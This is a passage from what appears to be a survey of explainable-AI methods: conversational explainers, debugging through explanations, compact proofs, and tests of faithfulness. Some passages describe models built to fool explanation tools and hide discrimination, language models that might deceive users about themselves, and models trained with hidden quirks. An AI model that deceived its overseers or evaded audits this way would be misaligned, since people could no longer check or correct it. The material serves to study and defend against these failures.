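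Xuan and colleagues tested it with 316 people, who saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group had only a short note on what the explanation meant. A second had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Navigator. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then everyone answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about new applicants. For six of these, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer when it was correct.

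| Help | Attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the Navigator also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. For attributions, their accuracy on these questions was 80.4%, compared with 67.6% for the group with the note. So they had learned to tell which questions the explanation could answer, and were not just choosing "cannot tell" more often.

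It is less clear how much the conversation itself contributed. The group with the note had nothing to interact with and finished in about 10 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the other two groups. A written list of common misreadings might have worked just as well. Even with the Navigator, people drew unsupported conclusions in more than a third of the cases where they should have said "cannot tell". The experiment also did not include counterfactuals, which were examined only in the interviews.

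### Three smaller studies from 2026

Nguyen and colleagues asked 30 people without specialist knowledge to use two versions of TalkToModel, the original and one that used SimXAI to handle the conversation. Both versions used the same diabetes data, model and explanation methods. With SimXAI, participants answered 92.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.0% with the original, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer. Most participants (80%) preferred SimXAI, 16.7% preferred the original, and the rest had no preference.

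A sample of 30 is enough to establish a difference this large. The 80% corresponds to 24 people, and the true share among similar users is plausibly between about 61% and 92%, so even the low end is a majority. But the researchers designed some of the questions to require several turns, and the original is known to be weak at follow-up questions. Both versions were also conversational, so the study can't show that a conversation works better than some other format.

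*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a chatbot with reading prepared questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a model that the researchers had trained on too little data so that it would make systematic errors, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All participants saw curves showing how each feature affected the model's prediction. One group could also ask a chatbot about the curves, while the other could read prepared answers. After 16 practice cases with feedback, both groups made new predictions without the chatbot or the prepared answers.

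| Measure | Chatbot | Prepared answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants in both groups did better than the model, whose average error was 120.6. However, every participant had some assistance, so the improvement may have come from the feedback, the curves or common sense about cycling.

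The study found no evidence of a difference between the two formats, but 42 participants were too few to show that they are equally good. Judging by the reported statistics, the chatbot could plausibly have reduced the average error by about 10 rentals or increased it by about 15. A reduction of 10 would be nearly half of the participants' advantage over the model. The researchers write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed effect was small, but that conclusion is too strong given this uncertainty. Participants also made only modest use of the assistance, and the researchers plan a full study that includes a group without assistance.

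The healthcare comparison by Barbu and colleagues is even smaller. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds to use the Explainability Assistant and a dashboard, both connected to the same decision tree for heart disease. They excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation for the payment. The remaining five generally found the assistant easier to use and its explanations clearer, but trusted both about equally. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two tools.

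Four of the five correctly identified which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction when they used the assistant. When they used the dashboard to answer the same question about another patient, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. Another participant, asked to describe the predictive model, named the language model behind the chat instead of the decision tree.

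Five people can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If one of the five makes a mistake, the true rate could be anything from below 1% to about 70%. The mix-up between the two models is still useful to know about, because a designer can prevent it by clearly labelling which component makes the prediction. The preference for a combined tool is weaker evidence, because it comes from three people and no such tool existed for them to try.

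Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. TalkToModel and SimXAI did well when people could use them while answering, which mainly tests whether a tool helps people find information. Kruschel and colleagues took the tool away before testing people, which tests what they have learned. Xuan and colleagues did the same and found a large benefit, but their chatbot targeted a specific misunderstanding and participants had to use it.

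### Correcting a model through its explanations

A conversation can also reveal a problem. If A's record is wrong, only the record needs correcting, but if the network itself relies on something it shouldn't, somebody has to change the network.

*Explanatory Debugging*, by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, proposed that a program and its user exchange explanations. Ordinary users can tell a spam filter that it misclassified a message, but they can't tell it why. In the prototype, AutoCoder, a user labels a few passages of an interview transcript, and the program predicts labels for the rest. For each prediction, it shows the words and punctuation that had the most influence. The user can delete a reason or highlight other words that should count, which the program adds as new features with a high weight. AutoCoder also shows how many passages each rule could affect.

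A later system, EluciDebug, sorted emails and let users adjust the weight of each word. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that it helped users understand the classifier and adapt it more quickly. Direct adjustment works because the classifier has a separate weight for each word. The weights in a neural network have no such meaning for users, so corrections have to be made through training.

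In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects a model's explanations as well as its predictions. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf, and an attribution highlights the snow in the background. Snow often appeared with wolves in the training photographs. The person supplies the right label and marks the snow as irrelevant. The CAIPI method then makes several copies of the photograph, replaces the snow in each with random values, labels them all "husky" and retrains the classifier on them.

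Another method, known as "right for the right reasons", changes what training tries to minimise. In a simple form,

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ over marked features i of (relevance of i)².

The prediction loss measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The second term grows when the explanation gives weight to a feature that someone has marked as wrong, and λ sets how much the term counts toward the total loss.

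Suppose that the loan network has a third input, which is 1 for applicants from a certain district and 0 for everyone else, and that it subtracts w = 0.5 from the score of anyone from that district. A loan officer marks the district as irrelevant. If relevance means the gradient, the penalty is λw². Suppose also that moving w away from 0.5 raises the prediction loss by 0.4 × (0.5 − w)². The total is then lowest at

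w = 0.2 / (0.4 + λ),

which is 0.4 for λ = 0.1, 0.14 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 10. The penalty discourages the network from using the district but never quite forbids it.

The penalty also applies only to the marked feature. If most applicants from the district use the same bank branch, the network can learn to use the branch instead. The method also depends on the attribution being accurate. If someone marked income as irrelevant for an applicant whose gradient for income is zero, the penalty would be zero from the start, so training would change nothing, even if a large rise in income would bring approval. A more direct check after retraining is to switch the district for every applicant on file and see whether any decision changes.

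Teso and colleagues report that a version of this loss stopped networks that analyse images of plants from relying on irrelevant features. They also cite a comparison of several such methods in which none was best on every test. A practical advantage is that people only have to comment on faults the model shows, instead of marking the relevant parts of every training example.

### Agentic interpretability

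TalkToModel uses a language model to explain a different model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand how it works. It calls a method agentic if the model takes the initiative over several turns, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to improve the user's understanding of the model. The model might suggest questions the user hasn't thought of, or set quizzes to find gaps in the user's knowledge.

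In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess program that talks could detect that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positions, and teach one of its own superhuman concepts through puzzles chosen for that player. In another, researchers question a model while they change its internal values, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A model trying to deceive them would have to keep its answers consistent with what the changes revealed.

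The model may give a false account of itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead its user. For high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals, they think methods that inspect the network directly may be more suitable. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a model may introduce further errors when it describes its own limitations, and that results are hard to reproduce or compare because each explanation depends on the path of the conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for others to examine, but the summary could contain the same errors.

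The surgery example is more convincing than the chess lesson as a way to check a model's statements about itself, because the researchers can compare each statement with the effect of an intervention. TalkToModel similarly bases each reply on a computation. In the surgery example, though, the evidence comes from the interventions, and the conversation mainly helps the researchers decide what to try next.

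For teaching, Kim and colleagues propose testing whether users can predict how the model will behave on new inputs. The test compares users' predictions with the model's actual outputs, so it doesn't depend on whether the model's statements about itself are true. A would have failed this test, because A expected the network to approve a friend with an income of 3 and a debt of 3.

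## What each kind of explanation demands of readers and engineers

A misapplied the explanation behind the tip to the friend, even though it contained only one feature and one number. A short explanation can therefore be hard to use correctly. Researchers have counted several things besides length, and some have run experiments with people to find out which of them matter.

### Counting parts, concepts and steps

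The most obvious measure of semantic complexity is the number of parts in an explanation, such as the features in a sufficient reason, the rules in a list or the nodes in a diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish this count from the explanation's length in bits, given the background knowledge it assumes, and from the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These three measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and a count of parts ignores how complicated each part is.

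One can also count the steps a reader takes to trace a decision by hand. The table does this for the loan network's three exact descriptions: the formulas for its hidden units, the two-line rule, and the one-line rule that income must be at least debt + 1 and at least 2 × debt − 1. Each arithmetic operation, comparison or ReLU counts as one step.

| Description | Steps for A (income 3, debt 2.5) | Steps for an applicant with income 5, debt 2 |
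|---|---|---|
| Formulas for the hidden units | 6 | 6 |
| Two-line rule | 4 | 3 |
| One-line rule | 2 | 5 |

Neither rule is simpler for every applicant. The one-line rule is quicker for A, who fails its first condition and can stop there. The other applicant has to check both of that rule's conditions, so the two-line rule is quicker for them.

A writer could shorten the two-line rule by defining a "required income" and saying that the network approves anyone who has it, but the reader would then have to learn one more concept.

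### Seconds per line and per concept

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off in an early set of experiments, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). Participants saw some facts about an alien, a list of rules and a recommendation, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In one example, a coughing alien counts as "windy", and the recommendation for a windy weekend is fruit and grains. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so they could vary one kind of complexity at a time.

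The six experiments had 100 recruits each. Three were about recipes, and three had matching questions about medicines. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 seconds | +3.3 seconds |
| One more term in a rule's output | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more appearance of the relevant conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 |
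| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 |

The estimates for output terms are too uncertain to rule out chance after allowing for the number of tests. Lines and new concepts clearly slowed people down. People were slower with named concepts than with long clauses and liked them less, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time.

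That result may not apply to explanations that people use repeatedly. Every question concerned a different alien with its own rules, so participants had little chance to save time by reusing a definition they had learned. A loan officer who applies the same "required income" to hundreds of applicants might well benefit from the term.

Complexity had little effect on accuracy, partly because of the study's design. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded about a quarter of the recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions. The remaining participants took longer when the task was harder, rather than making more mistakes.

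### Running a model by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the number of operations predicts how well people can trace a model. Each of 1,000 participants worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, using worksheets that required only arithmetic and comparisons. They calculated each model's answer for one input and then gave its answer for a slightly changed input. The results cover the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had done their best.

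| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question, so participants did not do statistically better than chance on the changed input for the neural network. Even with the trees, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret, more than a third of participants got at least one of the two questions wrong.

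Friedler and colleagues counted operations by running each model in software that recorded every arithmetic and logical step. In one of their trees, an input that reached an answer at depth 5 needed 17 operations, and one that reached depth 10 needed 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees, although the paper's summary describes the decline more generally. The operation counts for the logistic regressions and neural networks did not overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a different kind of model.

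### Predicting a model without tracing it

People often predict complicated systems without following their steps. Most people could guess whether a language model will classify a post as political, although nobody could carry out its billions of operations by hand. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

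- **Available:** its concept readily comes to mind in that setting.
- **Compact:** its behaviour fits a single concept, even if the computation has many parts.
- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

The study tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants saw a ranked feed but no description of the algorithm. They practised predicting which of two new posts would rank higher, with feedback, then did the same without it.

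Five algorithms met all three conditions. Two sorted posts by likes or by date, and the other three used AI models to rate toxicity, writing quality or how factual a post sounded. People predicted these five correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6% for the hardest of the five and 61.6% for the easiest of the rest. Ranking posts by the share of commas in their punctuation takes very little computation, but it failed the first condition because hardly anyone thinks of commas.

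This is strong evidence that computational complexity differs from difficulty for people. The "if and only if" claim is less certain, because the researchers chose clear examples and classified each condition as met or not met, while real algorithms often fall in between. Alignment is also close to what the experiment measured, since someone who applies a concept differently from the algorithm will by definition make wrong predictions.

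The experiment tested what people can learn from examples alone, without explanations. A sentence such as "this feed favours posts with many commas" would give people the concept immediately and might greatly raise their accuracy. No description, however, would help them predict random noise in the ranking.

Participants could also predict rankings accurately without a correct idea of the algorithm. About 8% predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly with a theory that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. Posts with many likes tend to have many reposts too, so someone who believed that reposts mattered could accurately predict the order of a feed sorted by likes.

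### Explanations that shorten a proof

An explanation can also reduce the work of proving something about a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to judge explanations of a network's internal parts. They turn an explanation into a program C that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and prove that

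C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every network M of the given form.

If C returns 0.95 for a network, that network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The proof consists of the general theorem and a record of C's run, so its length is roughly the amount of computation in the run.

Two such programs can be written without explaining the network. One always returns 0, which is a correct but useless lower bound on any network's accuracy. The other computes the exact accuracy by trying every input, which is impossible for most real models. A good explanation should make it possible to get close to the exact accuracy with much less computation.

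Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP. The head gave about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copied what it attended to. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation.

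| Proof strategy | Operations, roughly | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem that if this type of transformer is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it is also right on the original input. The third also uses the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. The program assumes the worst case for the whole group of much smaller numbers instead of checking each one separately.

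The program must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves unspecified. Suppose one part of a score is y and another is −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a program that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. If the explanation shows that both parts use the same y, the program can cancel them first and guarantee 0. A similar rearrangement explains the difference between the last two rows of the table.

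For some strategies of similar length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely also got better guarantees. This supports using the guarantee as a measure of faithfulness, but the relationship was loose. A low guarantee can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof.

### Choosing between two explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to a kind of network that earlier researchers had explained differently. The networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The paper's verifier program takes the weights and the explanation as inputs. Its guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, though a false explanation can weaken it.

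The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. The same reasoning showed when a proof about the simpler lending rule also covers the loan network.

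On 100 networks, one of the earlier explanations never gave a guarantee above 0%. The paper's new explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. The guarantee was nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee departed from the new explanation in ways the researchers could identify. Among the 55 networks without these departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

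The earlier explanation described real patterns in the weights but left many details open. The program had to use the worst case for all of them, so the 0% result does not show that the explanation was false.

### Have compact proofs scaled?

Later work has extended compact proofs to more kinds of components, but not to a whole language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains the MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Each neuron contributes a rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. This let the researchers put an upper bound on the MLP's error without trying every pair of numbers. They counted a bound as meaningful if it kept the relative error below 100%, which is a modest standard.

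In all of these studies, people had to write a new proof strategy for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe many layers with one shared list of features. In a 33-million-parameter language model, the recipe gives meaningful limits for a single MLP layer but not for the full model.

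The difficulty is that errors grow from layer to layer. If a layer can multiply an earlier error by at most K and adds an error e of its own, the limit follows

new limit = K × old limit + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.1, for example, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 1.5 after four. The real errors might mostly cancel out, but a proof can use this only if someone explains why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists, and suggest that researchers may have to accept estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

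Other researchers have obtained guarantees for larger models by covering only inputs close to a given one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use neural network verifiers to bound the difference between a layer of a language model and the sparse network that researchers interpret in its place. The bound holds for a region around an input, including versions with words replaced by synonyms. In GPT-2, the bounds were looser in later layers. Retraining the sparse network with verification in mind reduced the bound at one layer by about 90%, but the verifier could still prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20.

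Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because verifiers could not yet follow the whole set of inputs through the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that avoids this step-by-step growth by approximating the stack of layers once around the input. It reports certificates for internal mechanisms in pretrained transformers, but these too hold only near a chosen input. Neither method provides the guarantee about accuracy over all inputs that Gross and colleagues wanted.

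Even a method that scaled would need a precise definition of a correct answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but a bank has no formula for determining whether an applicant would have repaid a loan.

### Turning model inputs back into readable features

Engineers also have to translate between the numbers a model uses and the facts readers know. Suppose the bank rescales incomes by subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 before they enter the network. A counterfactual search would then give A a target income of 0.5, which is 4 in the original units.

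*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example about house prices. An explanation lists a median income of 1.23 and a separate yes-or-no feature for each kind of location. The software converts the income to $34,231 and the coordinates to the name of a neighbourhood. Developers mark which conversions the model needs and which help readers, and the software applies or reverses them as required. Without such a system, engineers must write new conversion code whenever they try another explanation method or change how they prepare the data.

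In 2023, Zytek and colleagues, who developed Pyreal, compared it with 12 other packages, including SHAP, LIME and the What-If Tool, and found that none of the others did these conversions automatically. Software can't decide which features readers will understand, so someone still has to ask them.

### Access, knowledge and software

The main families of methods differ most in the access they need.

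| Method | Access to the model | Outside knowledge | Examples of software | Main cost | What an update can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals and recourse | queries; gradients speed up the search | which features can change; for recourse, a causal graph | DiCE, Alibi; DoWhy for causal models | the search; for recourse, establishing the graph | the promised decision |
| Provable sufficient reasons | weights | a realistic range for each feature | Marabou, α,β-CROWN | verifier queries, which are NP-hard | the proof |
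| Interventions on activations | weights and hidden values | a hypothesis about the algorithm | TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene | many runs and much expert time | the label attached to a unit |
| Exact trees and diagrams | weights, or the trees of a forest | a property to prove, if any | Forest GUMP | a number of regions that can grow exponentially | exact agreement |
| Imitating trees and automata | queries; VIPER also needs estimates of future reward | a property to check | scikit-learn for trees; LearnLib and AALpy for automata | queries and repeated training | agreement on changed cases |
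| Programs from transformers | weights or attention patterns; sometimes a special architecture and new training | a set of allowed operations | PySR for symbolic regression | extraction and simplification; about $150 for the 1,664 attention programs | the match between program and network |
| Conversations | queries, training data and a separate language model | readable feature names and a list of functions | TalkToModel | building and testing the interface | stored answers and the meaning of commands |

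A well-known package may no longer receive updates, and research prototypes such as TalkToModel come with no promise of support. Before relying on either, a team should check when it was last released, whether it works with the current version of the library that runs the model, and whether it supports every operation the model uses. A verifier that handles ReLU units, for instance, may not handle every kind of layer in a transformer.

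The outside knowledge can be harder to obtain than the software, because no package can supply the causal graph or a realistic range of incomes.

### After the bank retrains its network

Suppose the bank retrains the loan network, and the extra penalty now starts at a debt of 1.5 instead of 2. A has meanwhile reduced the debt to 2, the target given by the old counterfactual. The new score is 0.5, so A's application fails again. One query reveals the problem, and a new search finds that A now has to reduce the debt to 1.75.

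Other explanations fail less visibly. If incomes can't exceed 3.5, a debt of 2.5 still guarantees a refusal, but the bank has to run the verifier again to know this, because the old proof only covers the old weights. The exact rule for debts above 2 now sets the required income too low by 0.5. A chatbot that still used the old rule would give fluent but wrong answers. A change in how the bank rescales incomes could cause the same kind of error even if the explanation method worked correctly.

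Retraining can also swap the roles of h1 and h2 while leaving every decision unchanged. All the counterfactuals, sufficient reasons and exact rules would remain true, but an engineer's note that "h2 is the extra penalty on debt" would become false. Setting h2 to zero would remove the part of the score that counts in an applicant's favour. The engineer could not detect this by comparing the outputs of the old and new networks, and would have to repeat the intervention.

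## Tests of whether explanations are faithful

An engineer can check the note "h2 is the extra penalty on debt" with one intervention, because it concerns one unit. A surrogate implies a claim about every input and an attribution about every feature, so researchers test many cases and report a score. The usual score for surrogates is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree.

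### How 96% agreement can hide a coin toss

The surrogate "approve if income is at least debt + 1" does not use h2. If incomes and debts are spread evenly from 0 to 5, the applicants fill a square of area 25, and the share of applicants in any region is its area divided by 25.

The surrogate and the network disagree when income is at least debt + 1 but below 2 × debt − 1. These applicants form a triangle whose corners, written as (income, debt), are (3, 2), (5, 3) and (5, 4). Its area is ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, so the two disagree on 1/25, or 4%, of applicants, and fidelity is 96%.

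The applicants with debts above 2 whom the surrogate approves form a larger triangle with corners (3, 2), (5, 2) and (5, 4) and an area of ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. The triangle of disagreement lies inside it and has an area of 1, so the network refuses half of these applicants, and the surrogate's approval predicts the network's decision no better than chance.

Overall fidelity looks good mainly because most applicants are easy refusals. The network approves only 28% of the square, so a surrogate that refused everybody would have a fidelity of 72%. Fidelity also depends on who applies, and would be 100% if nobody owed more than 2. A fidelity score is therefore much more informative when reported with the score of such a trivial rule and separate scores for the groups that matter.

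### What different tests assume

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed automatic metrics for evaluating explanations. They combined similar metrics into 41 groups and arranged the groups in five levels by how much each depends on the model or interferes with it.

| What the test needs | Groups of metrics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation and the input | 13 | number of features in the explanation |
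| The model's outputs or internal values | 13 | fidelity of a surrogate |
| Changes to the input | 7 | deleting features |
| Changes to the model | 6 | randomising its weights |
| Special data or a special model | 2 | comparison with a known correct explanation |

Tests on the first level don't use the model, so an invented explanation can score well on them. Tests further down the table can provide stronger evidence, but they require more assumptions, and those on the last two levels often evaluate a method on a different model from the one in use. About half of the 41 groups are meant at least partly to measure faithfulness. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and Dembinsky and colleagues did not test how often the metrics agree.

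### Deleting the features said to matter

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output more than removing others. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that proposed versions of this test. But a network needs a number for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value, and the result depends on the replacement.

| Replacement values | Score after replacing income | Score after replacing debt |
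|---|---|---|
| 0 for either feature | −0.5 | 3 |
| 2.5 for either, the average applicant | −0.5 | 0 |
| Income 4 or debt 1, from a successful applicant | 1 | 2 |

With zeros, debt matters six times as much as income, but with averages it does not matter at all, because A's debt is average.

Deletion can also miss a feature that has a substitute. If the network received A's debt from two credit agencies and used the larger figure, replacing either figure with zero would change nothing, although the debt was decisive.

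A further problem with images is that a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may change because the picture is strange, whatever the patches covered. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the features ranked most important from all the training images and training a new network on them. By this test, several popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. The new network has seen such patches in training, but it may have learned to use features that the original ignored.

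*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) suggests designing models so that faithfulness is easy to measure. One way is to train a model from the start on inputs with randomly missing parts, so that the inputs in the deletion test resemble those it was trained on.

A feature can also pass a deletion test and still mislead a reader about the world. Suppose the bank's income figure includes one-off bonuses, and the network subtracts a separate "bonus" column to recover normal income. Deleting that column changes the score even if bonuses have nothing to do with repayment. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, gradients, counterfactuals and the deletion test itself among the methods that give suppressors importance. This is a serious objection to reading an attribution as a discovery about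 borrowers, but a weaker one to reading it as a description of the network, which does use the column.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and computed the maps again. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that looked almost the same as before. These maps mostly traced edges in the photograph, and a person could easily have mistaken them for explanations of the network's output.

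A method that fails this test badly is a poor guide to what a network has learned, but passing is much weaker evidence that a method is a good guide. The plain gradient passes because it depends on the weights, but it can be zero for a feature that would change the decision, as the loan network showed. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that even uninformative maps can score very well, because one noisy map does not resemble another. The test is best used to eliminate methods, and it can't rank those that remain.

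### Comparing methods with one another

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often differed on which features mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. They called this the disagreement problem. The credit-risk comparison of SHAP and LIME described earlier is a typical case.

Two methods can disagree even when both are correct. The three attributions for A were all correct, but they differed because they compared A with different references. Methods that use the same unrealistic inputs can also share the same error, so agreement between them does not prove that they are faithful. Someone can exploit this shared error.

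### Models built to fool the explainer

LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on artificial variations of a real input. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how to exploit this. They trained a classifier to recognise the artificial inputs and used it to build a model that applied a discriminatory rule to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to inputs that looked artificial. The model discriminated against real people, but the explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

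A dishonest bank could do the same with a model that subtracts 0.5 from the score of every real applicant from a certain district, but uses the ordinary loan network for records that look artificial. LIME's formula would then include only income and debt. Its fidelity would be nearly perfect on LIME's own variations, but that fidelity would not measure how well the formula matches the model on real applicants.

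A direct query can still catch this particular model. A real applicant from the district with an income of 4 and a debt of 2.5 would score 1 on the ordinary network, but the penalty lowers the score to 0.5 and the bank refuses the loan. The penalty applies only to records that look real and come from the district, so if an auditor changes only the district, the score rises to 1 and the decision changes. The attack works against LIME because the one real record counts for little among thousands of artificial ones. A more careful cheat could use a substitute for the district, such as the bank branch, and the auditor would then have to compare groups of real applicants or examine the weights.

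### Planting the right answer

All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows the true explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating a case where they know it. This is the most common idea in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications.

Many of these studies use data in which the relevant features are known. They might generate loan records in which only debt affects repayment, train a network, and count an attribution as correct if it ranks debt first. But the network may have learned to use something else that correlates with debt, and then a faithful attribution would be marked wrong. Building a known mechanism into the network avoids this problem. Tracr does so by compiling a known program into a transformer's weights, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a model with a known circuit. Such networks may be tidier than ordinary ones,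 so a method that works on them may not work elsewhere.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this is a real problem. In earlier studies, researchers trained language models to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word, and tools that read internal activations helped an investigator find it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

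The CHIVE system looks for unexpected answers and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, when asked to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), the language model Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 runs. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters a and b, the error occurred in only one of 30 runs, so the original names had apparently caused it.

Another language model then predicted which edits would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. The predictor did no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

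Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk is easy to spot because it appears in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, but the link between the cause and the behaviour is missing. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of this link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The experiment excluded tools that change activations, since these could come close to running the edit itself, so it is not evidence against activation patching.

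### Impossibility results for attribution

Some failures of attribution can't be fixed with a better algorithm. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties that people usually consider strengths:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all features add up to f(x) − (average of f over the reference inputs).
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

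SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the input. To see the problem, consider two models in which income makes its own separate contribution g to the score:

- Model 1: g(income) = income
- Model 2: g(income) = 2 × ReLU(income) − 3 × ReLU(income − 2)

Income contributes 3 in both models at A's income of 3, and 0 in both at a reference income of 0. Because the method satisfies linearity and completeness, it must give income a score of 3 − 0 = +3 in both models. But if A's income rises to 3.5, the contribution rises to 3.5 in Model 1 and falls to 2.5 in Model 2, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether a raise would help A.

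Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a class of models is rich enough, as ordinary neural networks are, then for any two ways of responding to small changes in a feature, the class contains two models that respond in those ways but have identical attributions. No rule for inferring a model's response from its attributions is therefore guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and attributions may still be reliable for a particular network. However, they also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight data sets.

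A Shapley value of zero does not imply that a feature has no effect on the outcome, but people often make this mistake in practice. For example, a study of clinical trials concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the outcome.

The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, with slopes of +1 and −1, but only for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. A's counterfactuals work this way, and the theorem does not affect them.

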